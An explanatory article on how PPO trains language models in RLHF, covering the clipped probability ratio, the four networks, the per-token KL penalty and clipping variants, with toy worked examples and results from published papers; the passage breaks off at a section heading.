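# The PPO objective in language-model alignment: the clipped ratio, the value loss and the entropy bonus

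## What does PPO do when it trains a language model?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It lets a system act, scores the results, and adjusts the system so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. From 2019, developers also used it to make language models' responses more like the ones people prefer.

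PPO is normally the last step in a three-stage process that starts from a pretrained language model. Developers first fine-tune the model on written examples of good responses. They then ask people to compare pairs or small sets of responses, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the human choice. Given a prompt and a response, the reward model outputs a single number. In the third stage, PPO adjusts the language model to increase this number. The last two stages are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts in the first stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The PPO prompts had no human labels because the reward model scored the responses.

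### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Reinforcement learning has a name for anything that assigns probabilities to possible actions, namely a policy, so a language model is already a policy before PPO touches it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start from this observation: hold the prompt $x$ fixed, let the model continue, and the probability of the whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

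$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $a_t$ is the action, meaning the next token. For a dialogue, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as everything the human and the assistant have written so far. Each new state is the old one with the new token added to the end, so the old state and the action fully determine it, whereas a robot's next position depends on physics as well as on its motors.

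Each response is one episode. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, and the reward model scores the summary only then. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, so later rewards are not shrunk as they are in other applications. A 40-token summary is therefore 40 actions followed by one score, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which of those actions deserve the credit.

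Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, the standard term for a problem with one action and an immediate reward. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also treats the entire response as one action. That description fits the reward reasonably well, but it fits PPO's arithmetic less well because PPO computes a separate probability and a separate credit for every token. The formulas below require the token-by-token description.

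A small example illustrates the four quantities that recur in those formulas. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the response is one token long. The policy gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. The reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 otherwise.

The value function is the reward that the policy can expect from a given state onwards:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward still to come} \mid s_t\right].$$

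In the toy case it is 0.3. The advantage is how much better a particular token turns out than that average,

$$A(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward still to come} \mid s_t, a_t\right] - V(s_t),$$

where the first term is the expected reward once the policy has committed itself to the token $a_t$. "Canberra" has an advantage of 0.7, and the two wrong answers have −0.3 each.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

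$$S[\pi](s_t) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t) \log \pi(a \mid s_t).$$

With natural logarithms this comes to about 0.90, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens and 0 for a policy that always gives the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, for instance from that of a fixed reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}.$$

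If training shifts the toy policy to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, its divergence from where it began is about 0.09.

Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for a real vocabulary and real responses, so another network, the critic, learns to predict it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then combines the critic's predictions with the rewards into an estimated advantage, $\hat{A}_t$.

### The policy gradient, and why reusing samples is risky

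Write $\theta$ for the weights of the policy. The aim is to change $\theta$ so that the expected reward goes up. But the weights affect the reward only by making some responses more frequent and others less so, which means that what has to be differentiated is a set of probabilities. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ makes this manageable. It turns the gradient of an average reward into an average of reward times $\nabla \log p$, and an average is something one can estimate by sampling. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the response then splits into one term per token. For a batch of $N$ sampled tokens, the estimate that Schulman and colleagues give amounts to

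$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the token $a_t$ more likely. The advantage sets the sign and size of the move, so tokens that did better than average become more likely and those that did worse become less likely.

PPO uses the advantage instead of the raw reward because subtracting $V(s_t)$ can remove much of the noise from the update without changing its expected value. The expected value stays the same because the token probabilities in any state sum to 1, so a quantity that depends only on the state adds nothing to the gradient on average. In the toy case, the raw reward would produce an update only when the policy sampled "Canberra", whereas with advantages every "Sydney" in the batch also contributes.

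The average in the formula runs over tokens that the policy has just produced, so strictly, each batch of responses can be used for only one update. This is slow with language models because they generate text one token at a time. *ReaL* (2024), a paper on a system for faster RLHF training, describes how each generation step feeds the last token back in to get the next. A training step, by contrast, processes a finished response in one forward and one backward pass, which is a reason to take several steps on each batch.

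Schulman and colleagues warn that taking several steps on the same batch with the plain policy gradient is "not well-justified" and in practice often produces "destructively large policy updates". In the toy case, this can happen once a few steps have lifted "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.9. The policy's average reward is now 0.9, so the true advantage of "Canberra" has fallen to 0.1, but the stored batch still lists it as 0.7, seven times too large. The "Sydney" samples cause a worse problem. They make up about six tenths of the batch, although the policy now hardly ever gives that answer, and each adds $-0.3 \log \pi(\text{Sydney})$ to the objective being maximized. This term grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so nothing in it stops the optimizer from pushing the probability even lower.

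Schulman and colleagues tested a version of their method with no limit on the size of the update on seven simulated robotics tasks. It averaged −0.39 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result any variant reached. One task, "half cheetah", was responsible for the negative score. They report that repeated steps on the plain policy gradient did about as badly or worse, but don't give the figures. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and were trained from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that unlimited updates can do harm, but it doesn't show how much harm they would do to a pretrained language model trained at a learning rate of around 0.00001, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues.

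PPO's remedy begins with the probability ratio of each sampled token,

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy now gives to the token $a_t$ in the state $s_t$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability it gave when it generated the token. A move from 0.3 to 0.5 for "Canberra" is a ratio of 1.67. Weighting each advantage by this ratio corrects for the age of the sample, and clipping the ratio, often at 0.8 and 1.2, takes away the incentive to push it further.

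### One training iteration

*ReaL* counts six operations in an iteration: one of generation, three of scoring and two of training. In order, the work goes like this.

1. The training code draws a batch of prompts and samples a response to each from the policy. These responses are the rollouts. For every token it also records the log-probability that the policy gave it.
2. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and returns a score. The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before PPO began, processes the same text and returns its own log-probabilities. From the two sets the code computes a KL penalty, a charge for diverging from the reference model, and subtracts it from the reward.
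3. The critic predicts a value at every token, and GAE turns rewards and values into advantages.
4. The optimizer makes several passes over the batch, the inner epochs. At each step the code recomputes the policy's probabilities, forms the ratios and updates the weights of the policy and the critic. The rollouts, their scores and their advantages stay as they were.
5. The updated policy takes the place of the old one, the code discards the rollouts, and the next iteration starts with fresh prompts.

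The settings vary widely between projects. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 responses for continuing a text in a given style and 512 for summarization, with four inner epochs of one gradient step each and two million responses in all. That is roughly 1,950 iterations and 7,800 gradient steps for the style tasks, and twice as many of each for summarization. *Baichuan 2* (2023), the report on a family of open Chinese–English models, describes training the chat models for only 350 iterations, after 20 initial steps in which only the critic learned. *OPPO* (2025), another paper on speeding up the process, describes hundreds of iterations as typical, and Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch are common.

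### Three policies and four networks

The training loop involves three versions of the same language model. The current policy is the version being trained, and its weights change at every gradient step. The old policy is the version that generated the present batch. It stays fixed through the inner epochs, and a copy of the current policy replaces it at the end of the iteration. The reference model is the version that training started from, and in the standard setup it never changes.

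At the first step of a run, the current policy, the old policy and the reference model are identical. At the first step of each later batch, the current and old policies are identical, so every probability ratio starts at exactly 1, but both have moved away from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues take four gradient steps per batch, so after the third step on the 500th batch, the current policy is three steps from the old policy and 1,999 steps from the reference model. The probability ratio compares the current policy only with the old one, while the KL penalty concerns the distance from the reference model.

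Of the three policies, only the old one doesn't need its own copy of the weights. The ratio requires only the probabilities that the old policy gave to the sampled tokens, and the code saved those during generation. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on training systems for reasoning models, lists them as an output of generation alongside the text. That leaves four networks in memory, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a study of PPO's memory use, describes as the minimum for the usual setup.

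| Network | Usual starting point | During PPO | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (also "actor") | The model after supervised fine-tuning | Trained | A probability for each possible next token |
| Reference model | The same fine-tuned model | Frozen | Its own probabilities for the tokens in the rollouts |
| Reward model | A language model trained on human comparisons | Frozen | One score per response |
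| Critic (value function) | A copy of the reward model | Trained | A predicted value at each token |

Stiennon and colleagues used the same size for their policy, reward model and critic, up to 6.7 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the precision that *RPEG* assumes, four networks of that size take up about 54 gigabytes of memory, not counting the gradients and optimizer state for the two being trained. The networks don't have to be the same size, though. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters with reward models of only 6 billion, partly because they had found that training larger reward models could be unstable.

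### The combined objective

The two networks in training need something to optimize. Schulman and colleagues put it into a single expression, the ninth equation of their paper, which the optimizer maximizes approximately in each iteration:

$$L_t^{\text{CLIP+VF+S}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\, L_t^{\text{VF}}(\theta) + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right].$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over a batch of sampled tokens. The first term, $L_t^{\text{CLIP}}$, is the clipped surrogate objective, built from the probability ratio $r_t(\theta)$ and the estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$. It is called a "surrogate" because the optimizer maximizes it, on the old policy's samples, in place of the expected reward. The second term, $L_t^{\text{VF}}$, is the value loss $(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$, the squared gap between the critic's prediction and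 a target computed from the rollout. It is subtracted because a smaller error is better. The third term, $S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$, is the entropy of the policy at the state $s_t$, added as a bonus. The developer chooses the fixed coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, which weight the value loss and the entropy bonus relative to the first term. The policy and the critic share the symbol $\theta$ because the expression allows one network to serve as both. The reference model does not appear in the expression, but in the language-model version it affects the objective through the KL penalty included in the rewards, from which the code computes $\hat{A}_t$ and $V_t^{\text{targ}}$.

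## How does the clipped ratio limit an update?

The first term of the combined objective, $L_t^{\text{CLIP}}$, limits the update. It weights the old samples by the probability ratio, clips that ratio, and keeps the smaller of the clipped and unclipped results.

### Weighting the old samples

Suppose the optimizer has already taken a step or two on a batch. The useful quantity now is the average advantage of the tokens the current policy would choose, but the batch holds tokens that the old policy chose. For a single state, multiplying and dividing by the old probability converts one average into the other:

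$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[r(\theta)\,A(s,a)\right].$$

Weighting the old samples by the probability ratio is called importance weighting. In the example of the Australian capital, if the policy moves from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the ratios are 0.67, 1.67 and 1. The weighted average advantage of the old samples is then 0.20, which equals the rise in expected reward from 0.3 to 0.5.

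Averaged over a batch, this gives the unclipped surrogate objective,

$$L^{\text{CPI}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\right].$$

Schulman and colleagues took the unclipped objective and its superscript, CPI, from an earlier method, conservative policy iteration. In code, the ratio is usually computed as the exponential of the difference between two log-probabilities. Token probabilities can be tiny, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method avoids dividing one tiny number by another.

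The weighting corrects for the choice of token but not for the text before it. The old policy generated the prefixes in the batch, and a policy that has changed a good deal would generate different ones. The surrogate is therefore reliable only near the old policy, in a region called the trust region, and nothing in $L^{\text{CPI}}$ keeps the policy there. Each token's contribution is linear in $r$. A token with an old probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +2 contributes 2 at the start and 20 if its probability rises to 1. If the advantage is −2, the contribution keeps increasing until the probability reaches zero, where it is 0. This maximum is finite, whereas the logarithm in the plain policy gradient would make the contribution grow without bound.

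### The clip and the minimum

The function $\text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)$ returns $r$ if it lies in the clip range and the nearer end of the range if it doesn't. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.2. The product of the clipped ratio and the advantage is constant on either side of the range, so moving a token's ratio further out doesn't increase it.

However, clipping alone also removes the gradient when a ratio leaves the range in the wrong direction. Suppose a token has an advantage of +2, but updates driven by other tokens have lowered its probability from 0.10 to 0.07, a ratio of 0.7. The clipped value is $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, and it stays at 1.6 while the ratio is below 0.8. The token therefore has no gradient, even though its probability should increase. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping alone on simulated robots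 and found that it failed on all the tasks.

The remedy is to take the smaller of the two expressions:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \bar{r}_t\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

Here $\bar{r}_t$ is the clipped ratio. At a probability of 0.07, the unclipped value is 1.4 and the clipped value is 1.6. The minimum is therefore the unclipped value, so the token has a gradient again.

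With the old probability still at 0.10, whether the gradient is active depends on the advantage and the new probability. If the advantage is +2 and the new probability is 0.11, the ratio is 1.1, the unclipped and clipped values are both 2.2, and the gradient is active. If the new probability is 0.15 instead, the unclipped value is 3.0 and the clipped value is 2.4. The minimum is the constant 2.4, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −2 and the new probability is 0.15, the values are −3.0 and −2.4. The minimum is the unclipped −3.0, so the gradient is active and pushes the probability back down. If the new probability is 0.07, the values are −1.4 and −1.6, and the gradient is zero because the minimum is the constant −1.6.

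| Advantage | Ratio | The token's term | Gradient | Example: new probability and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.8 | $r\hat{A}$ | Active, raises the probability | 0.07: 1.4 |
| Positive | 0.8 to 1.2 | $r\hat{A}$ | Active, raises the probability | 0.11: 2.2 |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | $1.2\hat{A}$ | Zero | 0.15: 2.4 |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | $0.8\hat{A}$ | Zero | 0.07: −1.6 |
| Negative | 0.8 to 1.2 | $r\hat{A}$ | Active, lowers the probability | 0.11: −2.2 |
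| Negative | Above 1.2 | $r\hat{A}$ | Active, lowers the probability | 0.15: −3.0 |

Clipping sets the gradient to zero in only two of the four out-of-range cases, so counting every ratio outside the range overstates how many tokens have their gradient removed.

There is a shorter way to write all this. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that each token's term equals

$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \hat{A} + \epsilon|\hat{A}|\right).$$

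The PPO objective caps each token's contribution at $\hat{A} + \epsilon|\hat{A}|$. Multiplying the clipped ratio by the advantage is equivalent to clipping $r\hat{A}$ to the interval from $\hat{A} - \epsilon|\hat{A}|$ to $\hat{A} + \epsilon|\hat{A}|$. The objective then takes the minimum of $r\hat{A}$ and this clipped value. The lower limit has no effect because $r\hat{A}$ is the smaller of the two whenever it falls below that limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with advantage +2 can contribute at most 2.4, and one with advantage −2 at most −1.6.

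The clipped objective limits how high a token's term can rise but not how low it can fall. If the probability of a token with a negative advantage rises from 0.001 to 0.1, its ratio is 100, and that one token can dominate the average. The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library, describes a variant called dual clip. When the advantage is negative, dual clip replaces the term with $c\hat{A}$ whenever it would fall lower, for some constant $c$. With $c = 3$ and an advantage of −2, the term can't drop below −6. But once such a token's ratio has risen above 3, no gradient brings it back down, which is the problem the minimum was meant to prevent.

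For language models, the clipped objective is calculated separately for each sampled token, so clipping can stop some tokens in a response from contributing to the update while others still do. Thinking Machines documents this per-token calculation for Tinker, its service for training language models, but with separate settings for the lower and upper clipping bounds, $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, instead of a single $\epsilon$.

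### A bound on the surrogate, not on performance

$L^{\text{CLIP}}$ takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it is never greater than $L^{\text{CPI}}$. Schulman and colleagues describe it as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. The clipped objective leaves out any gain from pushing a ratio past the boundary but counts any decrease in the objective in full. They plotted both objectives along the direction of the first update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The clipped objective reached its maximum at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy.

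An increase in the clipped objective doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which only approximates the change in expected reward. Consider a policy that writes "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. "Tails" ends the response with no reward. After "heads" the policy chooses again, also with equal probability, and a second "heads" earns a reward of 2. The expected reward is 0.5. Now suppose an update raises the probability of the first "heads" to 0.6 and lowers that of the second to 0.4. Every ratio is 0.8 or 1.2, so clipping to the range 0.8 to 1.2 changes nothing. The surrogate gains 0.1 from the first change and loses 0.1 from the second, which it weights by the old policy's 0.5 probability of reaching the second choice, so its total stays at zero. But the new policy reaches the second choice with probability 0.6, and its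 expected reward falls to $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 2 = 0.48$ even though the clipped objective hasn't changed.

A real guarantee needs a further term. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, write it, for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with expected discounted reward $\eta$, as

$$\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r A\right] - \frac{\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,|r - 1|\,\right],$$

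where $\xi$ is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. The second term charges for the average distance of the ratios from 1, and this is the theoretical case for limiting ratios at all. PPO leaves out the charge and relies on the clip instead. For language models the formula is of little direct use, since the discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 and both fractions are then infinite. A bound for responses of limited length would need different constants. It also assumes exact advantages, whereas PPO has estimates that depend on the critic and, in RLHF, on the reward model.

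### The gradient and the first step

Where a token's term is $r_t\hat{A}_t$, its gradient is $r_t\hat{A}_t\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Where the term is constant, the gradient is zero. An indicator, equal to 1 or 0, combines the two cases:

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[m_t\, r_t\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

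$$m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |r_t - 1| \le \epsilon \ \text{ or } \ (r_t - 1)\,\hat{A}_t \le 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) both give the gradient in this form, apart from the treatment of the exact boundary. The second condition in $m_t$ covers tokens whose probability has moved in the opposite direction to the one the advantage favors.

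The indicator cuts off a token's gradient at the boundary without reducing it beforehand. For the token with advantage +2, the factor multiplying $\nabla \log \pi$ grows from 2.0 at a probability of 0.10 to 2.4 at 0.12, then drops to zero just beyond that.

At the first step on a new batch every ratio is 1, so every $m_t$ is 1 as well. What remains is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

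which is the plain policy gradient. The clip therefore can't act on the first step. In the runs of Ziegler and colleagues, with four steps per batch, it had no possible effect on a quarter of all the steps. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, adds the condition that the software must compute the old and new probabilities identically. It also draws the practical conclusion that a training run can have clipping enabled without its taking effect.

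Ratios can move away from 1 when the optimizer goes over the same batch more than once, or when the code splits the batch into minibatches, because the weights have already changed by the second minibatch. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, found that the popular training library verl supports both, while the version of TRL they used, another popular library, supported only repeated passes. The same recipe could therefore trigger clipping in verl but never in TRL. With one pass and a single minibatch, clipped and unclipped objectives gave the same update.

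Hsu and colleagues point out that the clip, even when it can act, doesn't bound the size of any single step. It depends on the ratio that the previous step produced, so if that step was large, the ratio may already be far beyond 1.2 when the clip takes effect. They showed the harm in a one-dimensional example where the policy is a normal distribution over actions. The reward peaks near −0.9 and is only noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. PPO found the peak and narrowed the distribution around it, but from about the tenth iteration the policy drifted away into the noise. A narrow distribution makes this likely because one sample from its tail produces a very large gradient. A language model's output layer doesn't have that particular weakness, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has no component larger than 1 in magnitude, however confident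 the policy is. But how far the ratio overshoots still depends on the step size, which the learning rate and the optimizer determine.

### How ratios leave the clip range

For a single token with a positive advantage, the objective has the same value at every ratio from 1.2 upwards. As Liu notes, a ratio of 50 is then as good a solution as 1.2. Above 1.2, the objective neither pushes the ratio higher nor pulls it back.

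After clipping removes a token's own gradient, updates from other tokens can still change its ratio, because all tokens share the same weights. Suppose two prompts ask for the Australian capital in different words, and "Canberra" has a ratio of 1.25 in one and 1.10 in the other. The first token no longer has a gradient of its own, but the second does. Since the prompts are so alike, the update that raises the probability of "Canberra" in the second also raises it in the first.

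Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take a token that the clip has switched off. If the gradient of the whole objective satisfies

$$\left\langle \nabla L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta),\, \nabla r_t(\theta)\right\rangle \hat{A}_t > 0,$$

then any small enough gradient step moves $r_t$ still further from 1. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. So the condition says that the batch as a whole is pulling the way this token was already going. Momentum can have the same effect. Optimizers such as Adam keep a running average of past gradients and go on moving the weights along it for a while after a token's own gradient has become zero. Across a million samples from their benchmark tasks, the condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

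With $\epsilon = 0.2$ on six simulated robots, Wang and colleagues found that over 30% of ratios lay outside the clipping range at the end of an update on Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, and that the largest ratio passed 4 on practically every task. The clip was still a strong restraint in these experiments. When they widened the range to $\epsilon = 0.6$ or removed the clip, ratios and KL divergences grew much larger and training failed on all the tasks. This fits the failure that Schulman and colleagues had reported in 2017 for training without a limit.

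A second theorem in the same paper shows that the policy as a whole could move any distance even if the ratios did stay inside the clipping range. The ratio covers only the token that the old policy sampled, so the probabilities of the other tokens can still change. If the sample was "Canberra", the new policy can keep its probability at 0.3, raise that of "Sydney" from 0.6 to almost 0.7 and reduce that of "Melbourne" from 0.1 to almost zero. The ratio is then exactly 1, but the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the old policy's probabilities, goes to infinity as the probability of "Melbourne" goes to zero.

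Xie and colleagues reply that this is an extreme case with a single sample. In a large batch from the same state, six samples in ten would be "Sydney" with a ratio near 1.17 and one in ten "Melbourne" with a ratio near 0, so the shift would be visible. The expected value of $|r-1|$ over the old policy's samples is twice the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Here that distance is about 0.1 and the average $|r-1|$ is about 0.2. Keeping the ratios close to 1 across enough samples therefore keeps the policies close in total variation distance, though not necessarily in KL divergence. However, a language-model batch may contain a given prefix only once, and the reply then depends on averages over many different prefixes.

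Liu lists several reasons why ratios still tend to remain moderate. They start at 1, and the optimizer takes only a limited number of steps. Because all tokens share one network, those with negative advantages can lower a probability that others raise. Noise in the advantage estimates can also limit the ratio. Suppose the same token appears twice in the same state, once with an estimated advantage of +3 and once with −1. Inside the clipping range, the combined gradient of the two samples raises the ratio. Above 1.2, the +3 sample has no gradient but the −1 sample still does, so the ratio falls back. The best ratio for the pair is therefore exactly 1.2. In text, this happens mainly near the start of responses to the same prompt, since longer prefixes seldom repeat.

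Tan and colleagues state that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, and that a policy can step arbitrarily far past the zone where gradients are non-zero, with no way back. They add that the objective still has guarantees of improvement and convergence in a theory called mirror learning. The two statements are compatible because the guarantees describe an idealized algorithm that solves each iteration's maximization exactly with exact advantages, while the policy leaves the zone in the approximate version, which takes a few noisy gradient steps.

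### Replacing the flat part

Clipping does not pull a ratio back once it is outside the boundary. Wang and colleagues addressed this with a rollback, which reverses the objective's slope beyond the boundary and multiplies it by a coefficient $\alpha$, set at 0.3 for most tasks. For the token with advantage +2, the value at a ratio of 1.5 is then 2.22 instead of 2.4, so moving the ratio back to 1.2 raises the objective. Their full method, Truly PPO, measures distance by the KL divergence between the old and new policies' whole distributions and penalizes it once it exceeds a threshold. Truly PPO scored higher than PPO on five of the six robots, by 15% on Hopper and 25% on Walker2d, and lower on Swimmer. The simpler rollback on the ratio brought no significant gain on Atari games, where actions are discrete, like tokens.

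Xie and colleagues removed the clip and put a parabola in its place:

$$r_t\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}\,(r_t - 1)^2.$$

Its derivative with respect to the ratio is $\hat{A}_t - |\hat{A}_t|(r_t-1)/\epsilon$, which is zero at $1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and at $1-\epsilon$ for a negative one. The parabola therefore peaks at the boundary where PPO's objective goes flat. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of +2, the slope is 2 at a ratio of 1, as in PPO, then 1 at 1.1, 0 at 1.2 and −3 at 1.5. The gradient shrinks as the ratio approaches the boundary and changes sign beyond it, so every token keeps a gradient except exactly at the peak.

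The experiments compared the two objectives on six simulated robots, first with three-layer policy networks and then with seven-layer ones, with all other settings unchanged. The measure for each run was the largest batch average of $|r-1|$ during training.

| | PPO, 3 layers | SPO, 3 layers | PPO, 7 layers | SPO, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest average distance of the ratio from 1 | 0.16 to 0.23 on four robots; 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two | 0.07 to 0.18 | 113 to 4,019 | 0.16 to 0.19 |
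| Robots on which it scored higher | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The parabola clearly controls the ratios better, but it is less clear that this improves results. With the small networks, PPO did better in three of the six comparisons, all on robots where its ratios had stayed moderate. The collapse with seven layers came at settings that nobody had retuned for deeper networks, and a lower learning rate might have prevented some of it. Ratios in the thousands also arise partly because the actions are continuous, and their probability densities have no upper limit, whereas a token's probability can't exceed 1. A token that started at 0.5 therefore can't go beyond a ratio of 2.

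Çağatan and colleagues tested the same parabola on language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. With the usual clip, training became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and had collapsed by sixteen in most configurations. With the parabola, training stayed stable throughout, although the reward rose more slowly at first, and accuracy on reasoning tests was about the same. Most projects use fewer than eight passes, so the result matters mainly for those that want to reuse samples more than usual. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model, at default settings. The parabola raised the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval, an automated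 comparison of responses, from 7.3 to 11.3, but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another automated comparison, from 21.8 to 20.1.

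## Why is a KL penalty needed as well as the clip?

The clip compares the policy with the copy that wrote the current batch. Every probability ratio returns to 1 at the start of the next batch, so the policy can move again. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten iterations becomes $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times as likely without its ratio ever leaving the clip range. At that rate, a token with a probability of one in a million could become practically certain within 76 iterations. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT for 500 iterations (256,000 responses in batches of 512).

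The clip restrains the size of each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large drift. The KL penalty restrains the total drift because it compares the policy with the fixed reference model. Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in 2017, but they measured it from the old policy, so it restrained each step rather than the total drift.

### A charge on every token

Ziegler and colleagues subtract the penalty from the reward model's score. With $r(x,y)$ now standing for that score and not for the probability ratio, the reward that PPO maximizes is

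$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The log term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence from the reference model. The average penalty is therefore the coefficient $\beta$ times that divergence.

As in the policy gradient, the logarithm splits into one term per token, which gives a charge for each:

$$R_t = -\beta\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right] + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token,}\\ 0 & \text{before it.}\end{cases}$$

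*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which the score comes only at the end but every token has its own KL penalty. The penalty on a single token can be negative, although the average over the policy's answers can't be. Suppose the policy in the example of the Australian capital has moved from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.02. The penalty for "Canberra" is $0.02 \times 0.51 = 0.010$. For "Sydney", which is now less likely than under the reference model, it is −0.008, which is a small bonus.

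These penalties are all zero on the first batch, and they stay fixed during each batch's inner epochs. In this form, the penalty therefore can't restrain the steps within a batch, and only the clip does. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), GRPO, the variant without a critic, applies the penalty as a separate term. A term in the loss has its own gradient, so it can also respond within a batch.

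The penalty also changes the policy that training is heading for. Without it, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. With it, Ziegler and colleagues give the optimum as

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In the toy case, where "Canberra" gets a reward of 1 and the other answers get 0, the optimal probability of "Canberra" is 0.54 at $\beta = 1$, 0.76 at $\beta = 0.5$ and over 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$. The clip doesn't change this optimum, though it can slow the approach to it.

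### Holding the drift at a target

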